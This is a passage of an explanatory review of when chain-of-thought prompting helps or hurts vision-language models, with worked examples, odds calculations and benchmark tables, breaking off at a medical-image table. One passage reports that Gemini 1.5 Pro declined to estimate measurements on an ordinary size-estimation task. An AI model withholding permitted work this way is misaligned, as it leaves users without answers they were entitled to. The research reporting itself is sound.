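# Chain-of-thought prompting and visual perception: when common-sense reasoning helps a vision-language model and when it produces confident false inferences

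## What a model does when asked to reason about a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about pictures. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write out reasoning steps before answering. Researchers first developed it for text-only models, where it improved performance on mathematics and coding, and then applied it to questions about images, with mixed results. The written steps can supply common-sense knowledge that the question needs, but they can also lead the model to report what a room ought to contain when the photograph shows something else. This error is usually an object hallucination, a statement that something is in the image when it is not.

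### How a VLM writes about an image

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLMs share: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small square patches, for instance 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers add information from the other patches to each one. The results are visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside text tokens (words or pieces of words). In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture becomes 1,024 visual tokens, according to *When to Think and When to Look* (2025). Each token covers a square 32 pixels wide, so a small object in the background may take up only one or two tokens.

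The language model then writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens v and all the text so far. It picks a likely one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

The v in every factor means that the image stays available throughout. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which the visual tokens come first, the instructions follow, and each new token can draw on everything before it. Every factor also includes the earlier text. Once the model has written "there is an oven against the back wall", that sentence is part of the input for the rest of the answer, just as the user's question is, and it makes later words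 that agree with it more probable, whether or not the picture shows an oven.

A longer chain of thought does not normally give the model more information from the picture, because the encoder processes the image before the model writes its first word. One exception is models that use image tools while they reason. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced two, o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate the user's picture as they reasoned. OpenAI has since withdrawn both from ChatGPT.

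### Chains, direct answers and reasoning models

The standard comparison holds the model, the image and the question fixed and changes only the instruction. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, write it as follows, with M for the model, I for the image, p for the prompt and q for the question:

- chain-of-thought prompting: r, a = M(I, p, q)
- direct answering: a = M(I, p, q)

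Here a is the answer and r is the chain, the reasoning written before it. One prompt for the first condition begins "Please first think about the reasoning process as an internal monologue" and then asks for the final answer. The prompt for the second is "Please generate the answer directly." An older, shorter prompt of the first kind is "Let's think step by step".

The model produces the chain of thought r from the same image and question it would have used to answer directly, so the chain cannot add information about the picture beyond what the visual tokens carry. It can put into words something the tokens encode, hold an intermediate result such as a count, or bring in general knowledge the model acquired in training. That general knowledge is the source of both the helpful inferences and the confident false ones.

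A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers trained it to. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) traces the approach to "R1-style" reinforcement learning, named after the text model DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Jin and colleagues note that the resulting chains are much longer than prompted ones and include some self-correction. Some VLMs offer both behaviours. GLM-4.5V has "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes (*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, 2025), and the thinking mode of Qwen3-VL works by inserting a marker into the prompt that opens the reasoning. A reasoning model differs from the ordinary model it came from in its training as well as the length of its chains, so either could explain a gap between their results.

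A chain of thought is not a transcript of the model's computation. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) treats written traces only as a source of recurring patterns, because they need not reflect what produced the answer and because outsiders see only a summary of the traces from the leading commercial models. If a chain mentions an oven and the answer is wrong, the mention may have caused the error or just accompanied it. To find out, an experimenter has to change the sentence and run the model again.

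### Perception, inference and the common-sense prior

For a photograph of a kitchen, "Is there a kettle on the worktop?" is a question of perception, because the image shows the answer. "Does a large family live here?" requires inference, because the model has to notice details such as the number of chairs or the size of the pans and combine them with what it knows about households. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, gives the example "Why are people wearing helmets?", which requires recognising a helmet and knowing something about cycling safety. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *A-OKVQA*, collected about 25,000 questions that need common-sense or world knowledge in this way. Jin and colleagues divide whole benchmarks in a similar way and find that chains of thought help mainly with reasoning. Their division differs slightly from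 the one here because they class questions that need outside knowledge as perception.

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture without using the picture. For example, it can correctly answer "Is there an oven?" for most kitchens by relying on its common-sense prior, which is what it expects before using the image. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses "common sense" to mean this knowledge of what tends to occur together in the training data. A statement is visually grounded to the extent that it depends on what is in the image. Ordinary photographs are a poor test of visual grounding because the prior and the picture usually agree.

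### An oven that may not be there

An example with invented numbers illustrates when a prior helps. Suppose that 95% of kitchens have an oven and that each photograph shows the whole room. Before the model looks at a photograph, the odds that the kitchen has an oven are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.

Now suppose the picture is dark or blurred, so that the model misses 10% of the ovens that are present and correctly detects none in 90% of the kitchens without one. Out of 10,000 kitchens, 9,500 have an oven, and the model misses 950 of them. The other 500 have none, and the model correctly detects none in 450. It therefore detects no oven in 1,400 kitchens, but 950 of those, or 68%, have one. In terms of odds, failing to detect an oven is nine times as likely in a kitchen without one, which lowers the odds that there is an oven from 19:1 to about 2.1:1.

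With a clear picture, both error rates might be 1%. The same "not seen" result then divides the odds of an oven by 99, leaving them at 0.19 to 1, or a 16% chance.

Next the model writes out its reasoning, including the step "this is a kitchen, and kitchens have ovens". That is true, but the calculation already included it as the starting odds of 19 to 1. If the model counts it as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 19 a second time. They rise from 0.19 to about 3.65 to 1, and the probability of an oven rises to 78%. The answer changes from "no" to "yes" without any new information from the picture. The result is worse for the dark picture, where counting the prior twice gives odds of about 40 to 1. The model then gives an oven higher odds after failing to see one than it did before looking.

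The prior about kitchens helps on the dark picture, where "probably yes" is the better answer. A model without it would be wrong more often. The prior misleads when the model counts it twice, or when it overrides a clear view.

### Do models combine evidence this way?

Limited evidence suggests that vision-language models (VLMs) tend to rely more on expectation as an image becomes less clear, as they should. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) recoloured objects in photographs to clash with expectation, such as a purple banana, and then drained the colour from the image in steps. For each image, they asked six VLMs either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or the same question with "object" in place of "banana". On clean images, naming the object lowered the probability of reporting the colour shown by 0.04 to 0.09. The image still dominated,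 and the models gave the altered colour on 64 to 79% of clean images. As the colour faded, the effect of the name grew in five of the six models, from a 6–12% relative reduction in the probability of the shown colour to a 10–36% reduction at the fourth of six levels. Whether the increase is the right size is unknown, because a Bayesian prediction that Xie and Alanwar built from each model's own prior and likelihood failed a calibration check.

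The kitchen sum multiplies odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms, and Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether VLMs do something close to that addition. They gave four open-weight models a question, an image and a text passage that pointed to different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a description of a grey one. They blurred the images and scrambled the passages by varying amounts. They also measured each model's preference between the two answers with only the text, with only the image, and with neither, which gives the prior. Their rule is

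s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

where s is the log-odds between the two answers, e_T and e_V are the evidence from text and image, π₀ is the prior, and the two β weights allow a model to favour one source. With only those two weights to fit, the rule explained 80 to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in the fourth, on combinations of blur and noise that it had not been fitted to. A rival rule, in which the model simply follows whichever source it is surer of, did clearly worse.

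When Barua and colleagues also let the weight on the prior vary, it was close to one for three of the models and between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5, so these models count the prior about once or less. But the experimenters supplied the passages, and the rule assumes that text and image are independent sources. A sentence that the model writes from its own expectations breaks that assumption, because it repeats the prior, π₀, in place of the text evidence, e_T. If the model weighs that sentence like an outside passage, it counts the prior twice. Barua and colleagues did not test this, and they did not vary the priors separately from the evidence.

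Another of their results suggests that the effect could be large. On clean inputs, the text carried 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because the answer is written out in a passage while a model has to interpret a picture. Two of the models gave the image more weight than the text but could still follow the text.

Earlier work points the same way, though on models that are now old. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then make false claims to support it. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect with images, where false statements placed earlier in a conversation led VLMs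 to give further false answers. Those statements were simulated, so the experiment does not measure how often a VLM would make them itself.

### The 2023 experiment with school science questions

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, the first well-known study of chain-of-thought reasoning on questions with pictures, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that writing a rationale before answering could lower accuracy. They took a small text-only language model of about 200 million parameters and trained it further on ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, some with images, that come with human-written explanations. The model scored 81.63% when it answered directly and 69.32% when it wrote a rationale first.

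Most of that twelve-point drop probably came from training one small model to produce both the rationale and the answer in a single output. A version that gave the answer first scored 69.68%, almost as low, even though a rationale written after the answer could not have misled the model. A cleaner comparison used one model to write the rationale and a second to read it and answer. This scored 78.57%, about three points below direct answering.

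Zhang and colleagues then read 50 of the errors and found that in 28 of them (56%), the model had invented facts in its rationale. In one, the question was whether two magnets would attract or repel. The picture showed a north pole facing a south pole, but the model had no access to the picture. It wrote that two south poles faced each other, reasoned correctly that like poles repel, and got the answer wrong. The model's rationales scored 90.73 out of 100 on the usual measure of word overlap with human ones, but a high score is less reassuring when a single wrong word, such as "south" for "north", can change the answer.

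Adding a caption of the image raised the score only slightly, to 79.37%. Adding features from a visual encoder raised it to 85.31% and corrected 17 of the 28 invented rationales. With the same features but no rationale, the model scored 82.62%. Generating a rationale lowered the score by about three points when the model had no visual features and raised it by nearly three when it did.

The text-only model is the extreme case of the dark photograph, since it had only its prior to go on. Of 50 errors by the version with image features, Zhang and colleagues attributed 80% to "commonsense mistakes", which included errors in reading maps and counting objects in the image. In another 6%, the chain was correct or empty but the answer was still wrong. The VLMs in the following sections, which cover the current evidence, are mostly far larger than this model and have the picture in context while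 they write.

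## Prompting experiments in which common-sense steps improved the answer

Writing a rationale raised the small ScienceQA model's score only when the model also had information from the picture. Experiments with larger models similarly suggest that common-sense steps help when they start from visible details and the question requires inferring something the picture doesn't show.

The two oldest experiments, "See, Think, Confirm" and "Description then Decision", used models that are now several generations out of date. Their scores are only of historical interest, but both experiments also tested which steps of the method mattered.

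### See, Think, Confirm

In *Visual Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Knowledge-Based Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) modelled their method on how a person might answer "What is the name of the room?" The person sees the furniture, thinks about the relevant items (a coffee table and a long sofa with brown pillows), answers "living room", and then confirms the answer by recalling that living rooms usually have sofas and coffee tables.

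Their system needs several separate models to imitate this, because its language model reads only text. Another of their examples, a plate of food with the question "Which food item is the knife for?", illustrates the stages:

1. See: an object detector lists the things in the picture by name (knife, meat, beans, plate, napkin), and a captioning model writes a sentence about the whole picture.
2. Think: the language model picks the listed object that bears most on the question. The captioning model describes the part of the picture around that object, and the language model answers from the captions. Here it answers "meat".
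3. Confirm: the language model writes a reason, "the knife is for cutting the meat". CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence matches a picture, compares the reason with the photograph. If the score is high enough, the reason goes into the prompt for the next round.

The system repeats the second and third stages, with a new object each time, until two rounds in a row give the same answer or it reaches a limit of five rounds.

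Chen and colleagues tested this on A-OKVQA and on OK-VQA, an older set of about 14,000 questions that also need outside knowledge. They compared it with two other ways of prompting the same language model, OPT-66B. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | A-OKVQA validation | A-OKVQA test | OK-VQA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly from a caption and object names | 42.4 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
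| Write a rationale, then answer | 41.5 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| See, Think, Confirm | 46.4 | 46.0 | 44.6 |

Asking for a rationale first did no better than asking for the answer directly. Rationale prompting may have scored low on OK-VQA partly because the dataset has no human-written rationales, so the prompt had to use examples from A-OKVQA. For the same reason, See, Think, Confirm ran without its confirm stage on OK-VQA, so confirmation did not contribute to its gain there.

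The confirm stage of See, Think, Confirm also added little on A-OKVQA. When Chen and colleagues removed the written reason, the validation score fell by 0.9 points, and removing only the CLIP check lowered it by 0.6. Removing the part of the think stage that picks an object and describes it lowered the score by 2.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from looking more closely at the right part of the picture, although choosing that part also takes general knowledge. For example, one question was what a wall in a living room was for. The rationale-first method wrote that the wall "is used for a sofa" and answered "sofa", while See, Think, Confirm described the picture hanging on the wall and correctly answered "art".

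In the living-room example, the model infers what room it is from the objects in view. It falsely reports an oven in the kitchen because it reasons in the other direction, using the room to infer objects that may not be in view.

### Description then Decision

In *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, to describe pictures before choosing between them. They used Winoground, a set of 400 items, each with two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "water is on and under a vessel" and "a vessel is on and under water". The model has to match the captions to the images.

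The direct prompt asked GPT-4V for a choice, and the other prompt added: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer." With the added instruction, GPT-4V picked the right caption for both images on 75.25% of items, up from 69.25%, and the right image for both captions on 68.75%, up from 46.25%. It got everything right on 58.75% of items, up from 39.25%, compared with 85.5% for people.

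For a photograph of a cruise ship's deck, GPT-4V at first chose the wrong caption, "a vessel is on and under water". When it described the picture before answering, it mentioned a swimming pool on the deck and the sea around the ship, and chose the correct caption. In another item, which needed more common sense, GPT-4V had to match the caption "the coffee is poured before it is ground" to one of two pictures. The first showed beans pouring into what looked like a grinder, and the second showed someone pouring ground coffee. When answering directly, GPT-4V wrongly chose the second picture. After describing both, it noted that the coffee in the second was already ground, and chose the first.

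Wu and colleagues also split the task into two turns. GPT-4V wrote the description in the first, and a model analysed the two captions and chose one in the second. In the second turn, GPT-4, which saw only the description, got 78.75% of the caption items right. GPT-4V, which still had the image, got 80.00%, so the description had captured nearly everything GPT-4V could use. Both scored higher than the single prompt (75.25%), where they had noticed correct descriptions followed by wrong answers. In *Measuring and Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2023) likewise found that correct intermediate steps did not guarantee a correct final inference, or the reverse.

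A description of the image helps only if it is accurate, and the model can describe what it expects instead of what the image shows. Even in the best set-up, GPT-4V got 40 of 47 items about colour right but only 7 of 16 about the order of events and none of 3 about weight. One weight item showed a large ball and a small ball on a seesaw. GPT-4V wrote that the seesaw tilted towards the large ball and concluded that the large ball was heavier. According to the correct caption, the small ball was heavier, so GPT-4V had apparently reversed the tilt, in line with what one would expect from the sizes.

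### Spatial cues, common-sense statements and instructions

The most controlled of these experiments is more recent. Akasaka and Han (2026), in *When More Is Less*, kept three VLMs fixed (Qwen-2-VL, LLaVA-Next-1.6 and BLIP-3, with five to seven billion parameters each) and changed only what came with the question. The baseline prompt contained the image, a caption, a description of the task and the answer options. To this they added one or more of the following:

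- Spatial cues, which separate vision models extracted from the image. Some were numbers, such as an object's depth, and others put the same kind of information into words, such as which of two objects was closer.
- Common-sense statements from ATOMIC, a knowledge base of short sentences about objects, events and social situations. A program scored each statement for similarity to the caption and the detected objects, and kept those above a threshold.
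- Brief instructions to reason step by step and use the supplied information before answering.

They used two benchmarks. VSR tests 66 kinds of spatial relation, and EmbSpatial asks about cluttered scenes with many irrelevant objects.

Spatial cues gave the most consistent gains, up to 9.6 points over the baseline. Akasaka and Han added as many as nine cues, starting with the most useful. All three models did best with a single cue, and their performance dropped noticeably at around five. Cues in words generally helped, but raw angles and depths lowered accuracy for most models, by as much as 9.2 points.

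Relevance mattered for common-sense statements. Akasaka and Han varied the similarity threshold from 0.1, which lets in loosely related statements, to 0.9, which keeps only close matches. On VSR, all three models scored highest at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. At some lower thresholds they did worse than with no statements at all, for instance at 0.2 for Qwen and BLIP-3 and at 0.4 for LLaVA. In the overall comparison, the statements improved the scores of Qwen and BLIP-3 but lowered LLaVA's by 0.6 points. A lower threshold also lets in more statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether irrelevant knowledge or just too much text hurt the models.

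The step-by-step instructions raised scores by up to 12.2 points on EmbSpatial, where LLaVA and BLIP-3 gained substantially, but lowered them by up to 2.0 points on VSR. The gains from the three kinds of help did not add up when they were combined, and in several cases the full combination did significantly worse than a simpler one. Akasaka and Han report the best gain they found in each setting, so someone who has to pick a cue or a threshold in advance should expect a smaller gain.

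They explain the difference between the benchmarks by how clearly the picture shows whether the premises of the reasoning are true, and give two examples.

In the first example, a teddy bear is to the right of a cat from the camera's viewpoint but to the left from the cat's own. The question does not say which viewpoint it means. The model reasons that the bear is to the right of the cat and therefore not to the left, and it answers incorrectly. The first step is true only from the camera's viewpoint, and the second follows only if the question uses that viewpoint too. The model identified the objects correctly and did not invent anything, but writing out the reasoning turned an unstated assumption about viewpoint into a firm claim that the bear was not on the left.

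In the second case, a cat is on top of an umbrella and the question is about how close they are. Something resting on an umbrella is close to it from any viewpoint, so the model could safely infer that the cat was close. It wrote out this inference and answered correctly.

These two examples fit the explanation but do not test it. The benchmarks differ in more than the clarity of their premises, and Akasaka and Han did not compare the effect of the instructions on clear questions with the effect on ambiguous ones. They relied mainly on qualitative comparison for this part of the study.

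### Estimating size and distance from a familiar object

The size of objects is a case where common sense can supply something the image lacks. A single photograph does not fix physical scale, because a small object close to the camera can look the same as a large one further away. A familiar object gives the scale. If it is at the same distance from the camera as the target, then

real size of target = real size of reference × (length of target in the image ÷ length of reference in the image)

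Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning*, noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes used a reference object to estimate size or distance without being prompted to. Asked for the height of a stack of towels on a counter, it wrote that counters are typically about 36 inches high and that the towels came to about a third of that, so the stack was 12 inches high. Liao and colleagues counted an estimate as a success if it was between half and twice the true value. GPT-4o succeeded on 45 of the 54 questions (83%) where it used a reference object and on 114 of the 177 (64%) where it did not. The gap persisted when they controlled for the true distance and the source of the photograph, but it could still arise because questions with a convenient reference object nearby are easier.

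They then changed the prompt, which is a better test. The short version told the model to "start by finding good reference objects or object parts in the image." A longer version had the model list typical sizes and make a plan first. The table gives success rates on 101 new photographs for which the team had physically measured the distance between two objects.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Reference-object prompt |
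|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4V | 18.8% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.7% | 26.1% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.0% | 4.2% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34b | 36.6% | 32.4% | 45.1% |

In one question, the distance between two orange chairs was 47 cm. GPT-4V estimated about 5 cm when prompted with only the question. With the reference-object prompt, it identified a small side table that fitted between the chairs, took such tables to be typically about 50 cm across, and estimated the distance at slightly more than 50 cm.

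The largest gain in the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro's, is misleading because the model had been declining to give a measurement, which counted as a failure, and the new prompt mostly got it to answer. GPT-4o, the strongest model, barely changed. LLaVA gained on these photographs but fell from 60.6% to 51.8% on a second set of 170 questions about indoor scenes.

The method also depends on knowing the size of the reference. GPT-4o tended to use floor tiles as the reference, but they come in many sizes. In one photograph, it estimated the 7 cm distance between a bin and a stool as 30 cm. The longer prompt therefore forbids using floor tiles.

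In *Detection and Measurement of Hailstones with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Alker, Schedl and Stöckl (2025) had models estimate the diameter of hailstones in 474 photographs, either directly or by first naming a reference object, such as a hand or a coin, and then using its typical size. GPT-4o's average error fell from 2.04 to 1.12 cm with the reference step, but much of that gain may reflect fewer missing answers, which were scored as zero. GPT-4o gave no number for 160 photographs under the direct prompt and for only 14 under the reference-object prompt. If the 160 photographs showed stones of average size (4.17 cm), the zeros alone would account for about 1.4 cm of the original error. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because most of the missing answers were for distant shots, which tend to show smaller stones. The two models that had rarely or never failed to answer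 did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4's error went from 1.17 to 1.20 cm and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 1.28 to 1.47 cm.

Models from late 2025 still seldom looked for a reference object on their own. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked questions such as "How tall is this bottle?" about pictures that also contained an object of known size, which the questions did not mention. The commercial models recognised all of these objects when asked and gave 96% of the relevant facts correctly, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 estimated only 27% of lengths to within 10%, compared with 60% for people. Huang and colleagues also had six models write out their reasoning on ten harder pictures. On average, in 76% of a model's failures, the reasoning never mentioned the reference object it needed. Telling the models which object to use helped the medium-sized ones but not the largest, though ten pictures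 are too few to rely on.

A model can give a good estimate without measuring anything in the image. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 331 tape-measured dimensions of everyday objects. Without the pictures, ChatGPT 5.5 was within 10% on 36.9% of them, based only on how big such objects usually are. The best of 12 open-weight VLMs was within 10% on 30.8% with the pictures. Typical sizes probably help less with distances between particular objects, since there is no standard gap between two chairs.

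Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Metric-Bench* that giving a model the true sizes of reference objects helped little, even though it no longer had to guess them. Their model, which they had trained to reason from such references, averaged 47.6 out of 100 for accuracy with no sizes in the question, 48.3 with two, 48.6 with four and 46.9 with five. It scored only 19.8 on distances between objects, slightly below the model it was trained from (21.1) and far below people (79.4).

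### Conditions under which the steps helped

Of the three conditions the studies support, the one with the most evidence is that the visual premise must be correct. GPT-4 scored about the same from the description alone, which shows how well a model can do with a good premise. In the seesaw example, a wrong premise led to a wrong answer. The teddy bear example shows that a premise can be true but incomplete.

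Second, the knowledge has to be relevant. Akasaka and Han varied relevance directly, but they also varied the amount of text. For estimating sizes, the knowledge also has to be precise, which is why a counter is a better reference than a floor tile.

The third condition, that the question should call for an inference, is plausible but mostly untested here, because nearly all the questions in these studies need some inference. Written steps do not always help when a question needs outside knowledge. In a larger benchmark comparison, they lowered accuracy on knowledge-based questions on average.

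The worked examples are few and qualitative, and the researchers chose them to illustrate their explanations. No team changed just one step in a chain, such as the viewpoint in the teddy-bear question, and reran the model to see whether the answer changed.

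## The same model with and without written steps: benchmark comparisons

Most of the prompting experiments gave the model more than an instruction to reason, such as a caption, a depth cue or a hint to look for a reference object. Benchmark comparisons change only whether the model writes out its steps, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the steps or from the prompt that asks for them. In most comparisons from 2026, written steps helped with mathematics and hurt on counting, medical images and spatial questions. The losses are usually a few points, and several commercial models lose nothing or gain.

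### Twelve kinds of task

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested 14 ordinary models, from Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 12 sets of 200 to 600 questions. Each model answered each set once with written steps and once directly. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the six tasks where they report one.

| Task | Source of the questions | Average change with written steps |
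|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Super-CLEVR | −4.8 |
| Locating a named object | RefCOCO, RefCOCOg | −4.6 |
| Knowledge-based questions | A-OKVQA | −3.3 |
| Science | MMMU | +2.9 |
| Questions about several images | MUIRBench | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | MathVerse | +6.1 |

In the locating task, which the benchmarks call visual grounding, the model returns the coordinates of a box around something like "pink shirt".

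One geometry question shows where the gain in mathematics comes from. Four angles of x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 lie along a straight line, and the model has to find x. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked 168. With written steps, it added the fractions to get 15x/12, set the sum equal to 180 degrees and correctly found x = 144. The model only has to read four labels from the image, and the rest is algebra, which is hard to do without writing anything down.

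Counting, by contrast, got worse with written steps. In one scene with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter and four more cars, and answered seven. A list that leaves out objects gives the wrong total even if the model adds correctly. Common sense probably had little to do with the drop, because Super-CLEVR scenes are computer-generated arrangements of vehicles, and nobody has strong expectations about how many there should be.

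On logical and algorithmic puzzles, written steps often helped larger models but helped smaller ones little or made them worse. Written steps could still lead a large model to a wrong answer when its direct answer was right. One puzzle showed a hexagon containing the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1, 9 and a question mark. Answering directly, GPT-4o correctly chose 3, which apparently completes three pairs that each add up to ten. With written steps, it read the numbers correctly and tried several patterns, then settled on 6, which was not one of the options, and answered 8.

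Jin and colleagues do not highlight an average change for the other four tasks, which were general benchmarks, reading text, spatial questions and tests of hallucination. The hallucination tests are the most relevant to false inferences, yet they are not among the tasks with clear losses.

Results for one model on one task are not very reliable, because each model answered each question only once and its output is partly random. If adding written steps switches 40 of 200 answers between right and wrong, chance alone would typically move the score by about six questions, or three percentage points, in either direction. The averages over 14 models are steadier, although all 14 answered the same questions.

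Jin and colleagues also looked for what limited the models on mathematics and logic, where written steps help. They had OpenAI's o4-mini break the problems into sub-questions. Some required the image, such as whether two shapes were similar, and others required only text, such as solving an equation. In a manual check, 93% of the mathematical sub-questions and 88.5% of the logical ones were sound. Models scored about 20 points lower on the sub-questions that required the image, and those scores were more closely related to how well a model did on the full problems.

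### The loss on knowledge-based questions

The 3.3-point loss on A-OKVQA is surprising, because written steps are supposed to supply outside knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest that extra steps may be unnecessary or distracting for questions like these. One of their examples fits that explanation. The question is "What is the name of a famous man associated with this sport?", with David Beckham, John McEnroe, Wayne Rooney and Tiger Woods as options. With written steps, Gemini-2.0-Flash recognised tennis, went through each man's sport, and chose McEnroe. It also chose McEnroe when answering directly. The question needs only one association, which the model already had, so the steps could not improve the answer.

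Written steps could still make a model's answers worse, because each one may introduce something irrelevant. Akasaka and Han found that loosely related common-sense statements could lower accuracy. The result also agrees with the older experiment in which OPT-66B did no better on A-OKVQA when it wrote a rationale first. But the effect is small, at six or seven questions out of 200 for an average model. Jin and colleagues analysed the errors only for mathematics and logic, so it is unclear how many of the lost answers involved a false common-sense inference.

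Knowledge did help in one of their hallucination examples, the checker shadow illusion. Two tiles on a checkerboard are the same shade of grey, but one looks darker because of a shadow. GPT-4.1 wrote that the tiles appeared to differ, recognised the picture as a famous illusion and correctly answered that they were the same. The answer came from knowledge of the illusion rather than from how the tiles looked, so the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for a copy of the picture in which one tile really was darker.

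### Thirteen spatial benchmarks

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, studied spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer or how a scene looks from another position. They tested 17 models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks, and added four more models from OpenAI. The basic prompt told the model that it was a spatial-reasoning assistant and should solve the user's question. The other prompt also told it to write out its thinking before answering. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks, in per cent.

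| Model | Basic prompt | With written steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 | −2.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81 | 42.23 | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33 | 37.18 | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07 | 65.43 | −0.64 |
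| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.55 | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40 | 67.79 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65 | 69.00 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.86 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86 | 60.63 | −1.23 |

Kancheti and colleagues report an average loss of 3 points. For the seven ordinary open models at the top of the table, the average loss works out to 2.5 points. Two of those seven, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, provide little evidence because under both prompts they scored close to 38.8, the average expected from random guessing.

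Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with written steps on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Its largest drop, from 83.8 to 76.1, was on CV-Bench questions about depth and distance. InternVL3.5-38B's larger overall loss is less convincing because more than half of it comes from two benchmarks that use several images per question. On one of them, its score fell from 30.6 to 12.7, while every other model with a separate score on that benchmark in Kancheti and colleagues' table got between 23 and 35 with either prompt. Such a low score suggests that many of its chains never reached a usable answer.

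They also tested eight reasoning models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to reason about images. Seven of them still scored below the original model, which got 62.68 with the basic prompt, though two of the seven were within 0.2 points of it (62.61 and 62.52). When the original model had to write out its steps, it scored 59.68, and six of the eight reasoning models beat that. The training therefore seems to have undone most of the harm from written steps on these questions, without producing a real gain over answering directly.

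The scores of OpenAI's models differed by no more than about a point between the two conditions. Kancheti and colleagues think this may be because OpenAI's models reason more concisely. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per question, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and did not go back and forth with phrases like "let me reconsider". However, those 350 characters may be only a visible summary of its reasoning. GPT-5 also reasons before answering by default and may still do so when the prompt doesn't ask for steps, so the two conditions may have differed less for GPT-5 than for the open models.

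### Medical images

Written steps lower accuracy most consistently on medical questions. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five sets of questions about medical images, such as scans and microscope slides. The direct prompt was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", and the other prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Written steps lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set, and raised it by less than 0.1 points in the other. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets, in per cent.

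| Model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.43 | 59.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.17 | 58.19 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.41 | 61.87 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.42 | 62.09 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.13 | 67.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.47 | 46.22 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 58.41 | 57.02 |

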